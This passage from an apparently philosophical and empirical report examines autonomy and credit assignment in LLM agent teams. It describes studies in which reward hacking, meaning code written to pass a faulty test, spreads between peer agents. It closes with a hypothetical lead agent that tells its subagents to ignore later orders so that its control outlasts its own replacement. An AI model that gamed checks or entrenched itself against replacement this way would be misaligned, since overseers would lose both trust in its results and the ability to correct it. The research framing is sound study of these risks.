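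Because the models and tools stayed the same, the arrangement must have caused much of the difference, so a team's behaviour can't be inferred from its members' abilities. But the researchers chose the arrangement, so the experiment is better evidence that designers influence the team than that the team controls itself.

A lead that checks reports probably catches some mistakes, but the gap in error rates that one study found between independent and centralised teams exaggerates how much this affects the final result. Kim and colleagues estimated from the teams' records that errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised ones and 4.4 in centralised ones. These factors measure extra work caused by failures of coordination, not wrong answers. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, and the error factor didn't significantly predict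 success once the analysis allowed for the other features of each structure.

The statistical model built from these results explained about 37% of the variation in cases held back for testing. Two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks each. The most robust finding was that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. This helps in deciding whether to build a team, but it is not evidence about whether the team has goals or can revise its approach.

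### Dividing the credit

Credit assignment means working out how much each member of a team contributed to a result. The answer depends on the method. For example, suppose a team has a lead and two checkers, and either checker can spot a malicious script. The team succeeds if it has the lead and at least one checker.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one agent at a time. Removing the lead makes the team fail, so the lead gets a score of 1. Removing either checker alone makes no difference, so both get 0, even though the team needs one of them.

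The Shapley value, from game theory, instead imagines the team assembling one member at a time. Let v(S) be the success rate of a group S. Agent i's score is the average, over every possible order, of

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

where S is the set of agents that joined before i. Three agents can join in six orders. The lead completes a working team in four of them, whenever it doesn't come first, so it scores 2/3. Each checker scores 1/6.

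Blame works in a similar way. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing accidents, considers a case where two planners each produce an unsafe plan and either plan alone would cause harm. Changing one planner's output doesn't prevent the accident, so a method that changes one agent at a time assigns blame to neither. Changing both outputs prevents it, so the pair is the cause and each planner gets half the responsibility.

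However, none of these scores measures control. A lead that only passed on the first report it received would still score 2/3, because the team would fail without it.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, found a real case of this problem. They built teams of four or five specialised GPT-5.4 workers, some with a lead and some without, and tested them on four benchmarks. In every team with a lead, removing the lead did more harm than removing any other agent, lowering success by 16 to 34 percentage points on the Shapley measure. But replacing the lead's model with GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker open model, changed success by between −4 and +3 points.

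The lead these teams need may still do much of the steering, even if swapping it for another competent lead doesn't change the outcome. Two competent taxi drivers given the same address will both get there, and each of them steers the car. Swapping leads tells us about control only if the second lead has a different goal, or if we record how the team reached the result as well as whether it did.

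A team can also stop working for a trivial reason when an agent is removed. In the programming teams, only the Coder had permission to write the solution, and removing it lowered scores by 62 to 64 points in the teams without a lead. Any agent would look important if it were the only one allowed to write the answer.

Lu and colleagues also tried asking a language model what would have happened without a given agent, instead of rerunning the task. On the crafting tasks, the model's guesses disagreed with real reruns in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the reduced team failed. More capable models weren't consistently more accurate. Investigators should therefore be wary of relying on a model to work out from the logs which agent caused a failure.

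Credit also depends on what counts as success. In a team built for medical consultations, replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethical reasoning score by 6 points. We therefore need to specify a goal before we can say which agent matters most, just as we need a shared frame to compare the agency of two systems.

These experiments assigned credit using 100 tasks per benchmark, and people had fixed every agent's role. They identify which parts a given team depends on for a given score. An agent could get all the credit on every measure without being able to adapt, as the Coder would if it only typed out what the others told it to write.

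### Cheating that passes between peers

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied groups of agents with no lead. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by cheating instead of doing the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents in total, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

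Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check had labelled this code "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too. To confirm the cause, Vaid planted records that differed only in how many accepted cheats they contained. Increasing the number from zero to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for Luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

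Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer took over the labelling, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Even with the rejections, the agents had seen working code that passed the faulty test.

The designers' rules also contributed. Telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat when they worked alone and saw no teammate's work. This instruction also explains why the cheating rate was already 44% when the planted record contained no accepted cheats. The model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

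Vaid then built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On another problem, none of the agents cheated. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The neighbours' cheating may not have caused all of that gap, since seeing honest teammates fail also made agents more likely to cheat. The planted records are better evidence that one agent's cheating causes another's.

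Influence of this kind makes it hard to treat the lead as the sole author of what a team does. Suppose a lead gives its package checkers a shared file for notes. One checker starts approving package files after reading only their names, the others copy this from the notes, and forty files go unread. The lead set up the shared notes, but it never decided that the checkers should skip the reading. To explain the unread files, we have to say which checkers read whose notes, so the team is more than a group with a lead who speaks for it.

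The spread of cheating among agents doesn't show that the team is itself an agent, because a behavior can spread through a group without the group pursuing anything. To call cheating the group's own strategy, we'd want to see the group protect it or find another way to cheat when someone blocked the first. There is also little sign that the habit persisted once the agents that had it were replaced. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

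Because these groups had no lead, the results also can't show how much peers would influence agents if a lead objected. Vaid's experiments with warnings hint that a lead might have difficulty stopping a cheat if it objected after the cheat had been accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted.

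### Why a good score is not evidence of an agent

Suppose three model instances each solve a programming problem half the time, independently, and a short program returns the first solution that passes the tests. The system succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, far more often than any one instance, but as a whole it has no more functional agency than the fixed vote. The teams without communication in the experiments by Lu and colleagues worked in much the same way.

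A team's score may not come from teamwork. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the small team built by Żywot and colleagues scored 55% when its lead reasoned first, while a single model of the same size with its own tools scored 40%. However, the reasoning lead had stopped calling its subagents on these problems. Removing the shared record cut the score to 36.7%, so the improvement apparently came from how the system kept notes.

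A low score doesn't rule out agency either. A team that wastes its budget on coordination might still notice when its tools change and find another way to work, and an average over ordinary tasks doesn't measure that ability.

### An experiment that would separate the sources

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that most methods for assigning responsibility infer it from records of what happened, and that few change a suspected cause and run the system again. A study of the second kind could separate the influence of the lead, the subagents and the links between them. It might go like this, using a team of package checkers whose members can quarantine files by themselves:

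1. Choose a behaviour with two acceptable options. For a suspicious package, the team could refuse it or quarantine it. The outcome to record is how often it quarantines, so that a change of direction doesn't look like a loss of ability.
2. Give the lead and the subagents separate leanings. Their private instructions favour either refusing or quarantining, and the experimenter runs all four combinations.
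3. Alter one message partway through. Keep everything up to that point the same, replace one checker's report, and show the new version to the lead only, to the other checkers only, to both or to neither.
4. Run the rest of the task afresh. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this is necessary: a changed action alters the history on which all later decisions depend.
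5. Repeat the version that only the other checkers see, but replay the lead's original messages instead of letting it respond. If the team's behaviour still changes, the checkers changed it without the lead.

The second step could produce patterns like these invented ones, which give the percentage of runs that end in quarantine:

| Lead favours | Subagents favour | If the lead steers | If the subagents steer | If it takes both |
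|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Refusing | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing | Quarantining | 15% | 85% | 10% |
| Quarantining | Refusing | 85% | 15% | 10% |
| Quarantining | Quarantining | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the first pattern, changing the lead's leaning moves the rate by 75 points, whatever the subagents favour. In the last pattern, when the lead and the subagents all start out favouring refusal, changing the leaning of either alone has no effect, but changing both moves the rate by 80 points. An experimenter who changed only one at a time from that starting point would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

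Researchers already have most of the necessary tools. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that holds the history before a decision constant, tries alternative messages from one agent and measures the effect on the result. The fifth step, tracing an effect through intermediate stages, is a standard problem in statistics called mediation analysis. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that AI agent researchers have been reinventing it without reading the earlier work.

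The study would also need controls, such as two good ones used in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026). One pairs a lead with a single worker, which separates the effect of having a lead from the effect of having many workers. The other gives a single agent the same amount of text to work with as a team. Because models vary from run to run, the experimenter should also replace some reports with fresh ones from the same checker to see how much the outcome varies by chance. By the usual statistical standards, telling a quarantine rate of 50% from one of 60% takes nearly 400 runs of each kind. The experiments would have to run in a sealed environment, because a task can't be rerun after the team has deleted a live database.

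Even a clear result would show only which part influences the system. To test for agency, the experimenter could reverse the installer halfway through, so that it blocks packages marked "safe" and installs those marked "unsafe". One checker can see which verdicts went out and another can see what the installer did, so neither can detect the reversal alone. If both report to the lead and the lead corrects the verdicts, the lead has adapted, using the checkers' reports. If the lead receives only the message "done", and the checkers work out the problem between them and correct it, the team has adapted. In that case, cutting the link between the checkers should stop the adaptation.

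## Does it matter whether a system made its own structure?

Suppose a lead model looks through a package and decides to create three checkers: one to check the installation script, one to trace a server's address and one to read the network settings. An engineer at another company happens to have designed a fixed team with the same lead model and three checkers with the same instructions. The two teams differ only in how they came about.

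According to the difference thesis, a system that creates subagents and integrates their work exercises a different kind of autonomy from a system whose designers gave it a fixed structure. According to the parity thesis, only a system's present capacities count, regardless of how its structure arose.

The two theses clash less often than one might expect, because the ability to create a fourth checker is a present capacity. If the first lead still has that ability and the engineer's team doesn't, a defender of parity can agree that the first team has more autonomy in means, though perhaps not a new kind of it. The two sides disagree most sharply when the teams can do exactly the same things from now on, perhaps because the first lead has reached its limit on new checkers. A defender of difference then has to hold that having made the structure matters in itself.

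Neither thesis has a well-known defender in quite this form, so the two arguments below are reconstructions. Premises from published work are attributed to their authors, and the rest were added for this report.

### The argument for a difference in kind

1. A lead that creates its team controls the team's organisation. The lead of a fixed team has to work with the organisation its designers chose.
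2. A created structure answers to reasons that the system has. If we ask why there is a checker for the installation script, the answer is something the lead noticed about this package. For the fixed team, the answer is something the designer expected of packages in general.
3. We can trace each delegation to a decision the system made.
4. What an autonomous agent does relates back to what it has experienced and learned as an individual. This premise comes from van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*.
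5. So making a structure for the task involves a kind of autonomy that a system with a ready-made structure can't have.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil distinguish self-driving systems from systems whose behaviour is authentic. A self-driving laboratory, for example, forms hypotheses, has robots test them and uses the results to form new ones. It can run for a long time without human feedback, but people still prescribe what it does and how. Authentic behaviour depends on the agent's accessible history, meaning what that particular agent has learned and achieved. A single-celled organism lacks authenticity because it reacts to light the way others of its kind do, regardless of what has happened to it. The fixed team's structure resembles the cell's reaction because it would be the same for any package. The deciding lead's structure, by contrast, reflects what the lead has read in this package.

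The premise about control is harder to defend if the fixed team has more checkers. Suppose the engineer supplies forty idle ones, and the lead chooses which to wake and writes their instructions. This lead creates no parts, yet it's hard to name anything important that it lacks. The lead in the Fermat project was in much the same position with its 999 helpers. Someone who defends the distinction could answer that these leads create links between parts, and so have partly created their structures. That's true, but it makes the difference one of degree, because even a lead that sends two checkers back to reread a script has briefly changed who is doing what.

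The lead's control also doesn't extend to the lead itself. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a language model isn't produced by its own activity, or even directly affected by it. If a lead with frozen weights decides to create forty checkers, it is still the same model afterward.

Tracing decisions doesn't settle much either. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) describes a light that either of two switches can turn on. Two people, unaware of each other, each flick one of the switches at the same moment. Each is fully responsible for turning on the light, though neither is solely responsible. In the same way, we can trace a delegation both to the lead and to the developer who trained it to delegate. We can also trace decisions in a fixed team, where the log might show the lead querying one of its reports.

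The premise about reasons is better. By creating a structure, a system can respond to something nobody foresaw, such as a file in a format the designers had never heard of. But the lead does this by seeing what the package needs and arranging for it. It has that ability now, so a defender of parity would count that ability toward autonomy. Only the premise about individual history directly contradicts the parity thesis, and an older dispute about people bears on that premise.

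### The argument for parity

1. A fixed structure can adapt as well as a created one. The reweighted vote, for instance, met Miehling and colleagues' conditions for functional agency without creating anything.
2. Training fixed the disposition to create subagents. Chi and colleagues, for example, rewarded their organiser partly for keeping its workers busy.
3. A brain is no less autonomous for being inherited.
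4. So it makes no difference to a system's autonomy where its structure came from, and only present capacities count.

The premise about adaptation is true only within limits, since the reweighted vote would fail against an attack that none of its checkers could recognise. These limits don't undermine the parity thesis, which concerns what the vote can do now.

The premise about training rules out only complete self-making, and someone can think it matters whether a system made its own structure without claiming that the system is completely self-made. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out that nobody has a fully formed will "blossoming out of nowhere", so outside causes alone can't rule out autonomy. Training a model to delegate when a task calls for it also leaves open what the model will delegate, just as teaching someone to cook leaves open what they'll make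 for dinner.

Someone who thinks it matters whether a system made its own structure can reply that the brain is a poor example of a fixed structure, because an animal inherits only the general plan and experience keeps altering the connections, as it must have done in the octopuses that learned the mazes. But this reply creates a worse problem, because animals, including people, don't decide which of their connections to change. If the highest kind of autonomy required a system to make its structure deliberately, people would lack it with respect to their own brains. People do deliberately create committees and firms, but we don't usually think that someone who has never founded one has a lesser kind of autonomy.

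### Structure and history in personal autonomy

Philosophers have argued for decades about when a person's motives are really their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* notes that they agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten people's ability to govern themselves, but disagree about why. Structural accounts look at how a person's motives fit together now. Historical accounts, as Mogensen explains in *Once More Without Feeling*, hold that autonomy depends both on a person's current state of mind and on the absence of certain kinds of manipulation in their past.

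Frankfurt's structural account starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. He defines a person's will as the desire that moves them to act, and a second-order volition as a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. He imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to win, and so is a helpless bystander when the craving wins. The wanton addict never considers which desire ought to win. The willing addict is delighted with the craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt concludes that the willing addict takes the drug freely, even though the craving would have won anyway.

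On Frankfurt's account, a person has free will if they are free to have the will they want, whatever their past. He sees no contradiction in one person being responsible for another having free will. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes a blunter remark from Frankfurt's later work: if someone wholeheartedly backs the desire they act on, then for responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way".

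This supports parity and undercuts the difference thesis in another way, because a wanton can be very good at working out how to get what it wants. A deciding lead might create the right checkers and never consider whether it wants to be moved by the goal of checking packages. It would still be a wanton, assuming it has desires at all. Frankfurt's difference in kind is between wantons and persons, and a system doesn't become a person in his sense just by getting better at organising subagents.

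In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objects that second-order volitions are only more desires. Bringing them into a conflict adds contenders without giving any of them special authority, and a person might not care which second-order desire wins. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment to one desire leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary because it seems to be a refusal to consider desires of a higher order.

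Watson's objection matters to anyone who hopes to make a team more autonomous by putting a supervisor above the lead. The supervisor's approval is one more output, and we'd still need a reason to treat it as the system's own view. But the objection doesn't help the historical side. Watson's alternative is that free agents act on what they value, not just on whatever they most strongly want, and whether someone does this is also a fact about their present makeup.

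The main argument for historical accounts is about manipulation. One could require that all of a person's desires fit together, but Christman replies that brainwashers could produce a perfectly coherent set of desires, or even a coherent life. Christman therefore asks how each desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions, which are roughly these:

- The person didn't resist the desire's development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended to it.
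- The lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- The person's reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Mele points out that the rationality condition applies only to past reflection, so someone could have acquired a desire in an exemplary way and yet be quite irrational about it today. Christman replied in correspondence that the condition should cover present rationality too. That seems right, and it means that present capacities are necessary on this historical account, though not sufficient.

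In one of Mele's cases, an exceptionally kind person who has worked hard to become kind wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer, which someone implanted overnight. Even if the new values fit together very well, it's tempting to say that this person isn't responsible for acting on them. If so, two people in the same inner condition can differ in responsibility because of their pasts.

This doesn't show that an autonomous agent needs a past. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele imagined Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs, desires and values and can shed any of them. Although Athena has never done anything, Mele saw no reason she couldn't hold her values autonomously. Mele doesn't claim that such a being is possible, but if it is, autonomy requires only that any past an agent has not be of the wrong kind. Mele has so far defended only a negative condition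 of this sort for moral responsibility.

The strict difference thesis requires a system to have made its own structure. Developers could test this by building something close to Athena. They could copy a deciding lead and its three checkers halfway through a package, along with everything the four agents had read so far, and start the copies on another server. The copied team would have made none of its own structure, but it would respond to every report in the same way as the original. It would be very odd if the original had a kind of autonomy that the copy lacked.

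The engineer's team works just as well and isn't a copy of anything, so it has no original whose past it could share. The copy might share its original's past if the two are the same agent in two places, a possibility Mele raises about similar imaginary beings.

A negative condition is more plausible, but it concerns the origin of a system's values rather than its parts. Suppose an intruder rewrites the deciding lead's instructions at night so that it approves any package from a certain supplier. The lead then creates an ingenious team of checkers to find excuses for approving those packages. It made this structure itself, for reasons, and we can trace every delegation back to it. If something is wrong with its autonomy, the problem is how it got its goal. So historical accounts of personal autonomy support the difference thesis much less than one might expect.

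The intruder may not even have damaged the lead's autonomy. Mele's strongest cases involve adults who shaped their own values, but the lead's original goal came from its instructions too. Small children are a closer comparison. The philosopher Michael McKenna, whom Mele discusses, argues that it doesn't matter how a child acquired its first values, because they are a matter of luck either way. Mele disagrees. He argues that if manipulators gave a nice little boy a rascal's values overnight, it would seem unfair to blame the boy for being unkind the next morning, partly because he had already begun to learn from the results of his behaviour.

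A lead agent that makes decisions but gets new instructions for each job has done even less to shape its goal, so McKenna's view fits it better. The intruder has wronged the company more clearly than the lead has, because it took over the company's authority.

### Making oneself by unifying one's parts

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard asks what makes someone a single agent. Suppose the two halves of your brain disagree about what to do, and each sends its own orders to your limbs. Neither gets anything done until they agree. You are one agent because you have to act and have only one body to act with. Deliberation brings another kind of unity. People who deliberate see themselves as choosing among their desires, rather than just waiting to see which is strongest, and they identify with the principle they choose by.

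An agent needn't be the size of a human body, either. Korsgaard contrasts a nation, which is a group with a shared history, with a state, whose citizens have adopted a way to resolve conflicts and make decisions. Two people who can communicate may also become a single agent for one activity.

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (2008) contrasts two models of how people act. In the combat model, which she associates with Hume, reason and passion fight for control. In the constitutional model, which comes from Plato and Kant, reason and passion have different jobs, and an action belongs to a person because the whole arrangement produces it.

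In Korsgaard's account, people become agents by bringing parts they already have, such as the two halves of the brain, under one way of deciding. That is much closer to integration than to creation. So although a deciding lead appears to constitute itself more literally than any person does, this doesn't clearly favour the difference thesis. The fixed team with a lead already integrates its parts in this way. The scripted spawner creates new parts for every package but does nothing to unify them except count their votes.

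Many states also resolve conflicts by counting votes, which raises the question of why the fixed vote isn't a small republic. Part of the answer is that citizens can adopt and amend their constitution, while the checkers had no say in theirs. But the question also exposes a weakness that Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, finds in Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution*, namely that it conflates two kinds of unity. Procedural unity requires only some constitution, good or bad, under which one part can speak for the whole. Substantive unity depends on how well integrated the parts are. Even if every agent needs procedural unity, it doesn't follow that every agent also needs substantive unity.

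Korsgaard's example of a badly unified agent is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam. He goes for a walk to settle himself and stops at a bookshop to look for a book. Before he finds it, he meets a friend and follows him to a bar, where the noise gives him a headache. He goes home without finishing anything he started. Garnett replies that Jeremy does follow a principle, to act on his strongest current desire, and that even a just person could have such an evening with enough bad luck.

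A lead agent could waste a night in the same way. It might start a checker for the script, abandon that to trace an address, then abandon the trace to read the network settings. It would create structure all night by a consistent rule and might never reach a verdict.

Garnett also questions whether a principle of choice is any more a person's own than a desire is. A reflective person can step back from a principle too, and see it as one more force inside them. Watson found much the same problem in Frankfurt. This objection counts against Korsgaard's explanation of why some motives are the agent's own, but the point about parts still holds, because a system can't act as a unit until something settles the conflicts among its parts.

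### The four test systems under each thesis

| | Fixed vote | Fixed team with a lead | Scripted spawner | Deciding lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the parts? | The designers' choice | The designers' choice | A formula | The lead's judgement |
| What combines the reports? | A formula | The lead's judgement | A formula | The lead's judgement |
| Autonomy under the difference thesis | Little or none | Some, of the built-in kind | Little or none, because it doesn't integrate | Some, of a different kind |
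| Autonomy under the parity thesis | Little or none | Some | Little or none | As much as the fixed team, plus whatever its power to create allows |

The systems rank in the same order under both theses, but the theses differ on the step from the fixed team to the deciding lead.

The scripted spawner creates checkers by a formula and counts their votes, without judging what they report. The fixed team judges reports but creates no new parts. The fixed team is clearly more autonomous, so judging reports must matter more than creating parts by a formula. We can check this by having a model weigh the spawner's forty reports. The new system could catch the one dangerous file that the vote count let through. Its autonomy would come from the model, since the formula would still start the same forty checkers.

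Suppose instead that a model chooses the checkers but a program still counts their votes. The model might identify the installation script as the only part that matters and start a single checker for it. That checker's "unsafe" vote decides the verdict. This system can't question a report, but it has some autonomy in means because it chose well where to look. So creating its own structure can contribute to a system's autonomy even without integration, if the system judges what to create.

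The benefit of letting a lead agent create its own specialists depends on how well it chooses them, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose malicious packages come in ten equally common kinds, and only the matching specialist can detect each kind, which it always does. A fixed team of three specialists catches 30% of malicious packages, and so does a lead that can create any specialist but picks three at random. If the lead can identify the right specialist from the list of files 80% of the time, it catches 80% with only one checker.

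However, a fixed team with all ten specialists would catch all ten kinds. A lead that creates its own specialists has the advantage only when an eleventh kind appears that the designers hadn't thought of, because the lead might be able to write instructions for a new specialist.

That advantage could be large, since attackers look for whatever designers have overlooked. But it comes from what the lead can do, and a fixed team would have most of it if its lead could give an existing checker any instructions. Creating a structure can therefore add to a system's autonomy in means, but the case for calling this a new kind of autonomy is weak.

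A structure's history can still be good evidence of what the system can do. If a lead agent has rebuilt its team three times after surprising reports, we know it can reorganize the team in response to new information. If an identical team were on its first day, we could only guess whether its lead could do this.

### Whose autonomy is it?

When we say that a system "made its own structure", we may be confusing the team with its lead. The deciding lead made the team's structure, not its own, and the team couldn't make anything until the lead had started it. Figà-Talamanca discusses a similar case, in which a self-driving car's software steers it to a petrol station when fuel runs low. The software is preserving the car, and it preserves itself only because it runs on the car. Likewise, a lead that replaces a crashed checker is maintaining the team, not itself.

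In most teams like this, the autonomy belongs to the lead, and the team is redundant in Pettit's sense. The team has some autonomy of its own if no single member's judgement explains its structure, as when the Fermat helpers began writing their own subtasks. Korsgaard's comparison with a state suggests that members also move towards forming a larger agent if they settle their disagreements by a procedure that binds all of them, including the lead.

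The difference between these matters in practice when someone replaces the lead. Suppose the company shuts down the lead halfway through a package and starts another in its place. The checkers, their unfinished work and the shared notes all remain.

If the autonomy belonged to the lead, one agent has stopped and another has inherited a team it didn't make. On the strict difference thesis, the new lead starts with only the built-in kind of autonomy and gains the other kind when it creates its first checker. That's hard to believe if the new lead has read everything its predecessor read and would make the same decisions. On the parity thesis, the new lead's autonomy depends on what it can do with the team, and if the notes are poor, it may be able to do less than its predecessor could. But if the autonomy belonged to the whole team, the team that made the structure still exists and has replaced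 one of its parts, as a company does when it appoints a new director.

Korsgaard considers an even more thorough replacement, in a society imagined by the philosopher Thomas Nagel where everyone over thirty is replicated in new matter once a year. Korsgaard would count such a "series-person" as a person, because it could carry out long-term plans and have lasting relationships. By the same reasoning, the old and new leads could be stages of one continuing agent if the new one takes up the old one's plan.

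To continue the plan, a replacement lead would have to know what it was. It couldn't learn from a note like "checker 2: trace the address" why the address matters. Notes may also leave out much else, since in Vaid's experiments a fresh agent given only its predecessor's notes was much less likely to continue the predecessor's cheating. An unchanged success rate wouldn't prove that the new lead was following the same plan, because Lu and colleagues found that replacing the lead's model often made little difference to the score.

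A more informative test would be to ask the new lead why each checker exists, then remove that reason and see whether the lead cancels that checker's work. If it does, the structure depends on the new lead's reasons, even though another lead created it. If the new lead keeps the checkers running only because they were there when it started, they have become a fixed structure.

The new lead might also have a different goal. Garnett discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. He expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to, even if he asks. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself, because he treats his future reasons as obstacles. Garnett replies that even a virtuous person might have a duty to do something similar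 if she foresaw her own moral decline.

A lead that expected the company to replace it could do the same thing, for instance by telling its checkers to ignore any later order to approve a package. Even if it did this to keep the company safe, it would still be controlling the team after the company tried to put another lead in charge. The company would therefore need to replace the lead and also check the instructions the old lead left with its subagents.
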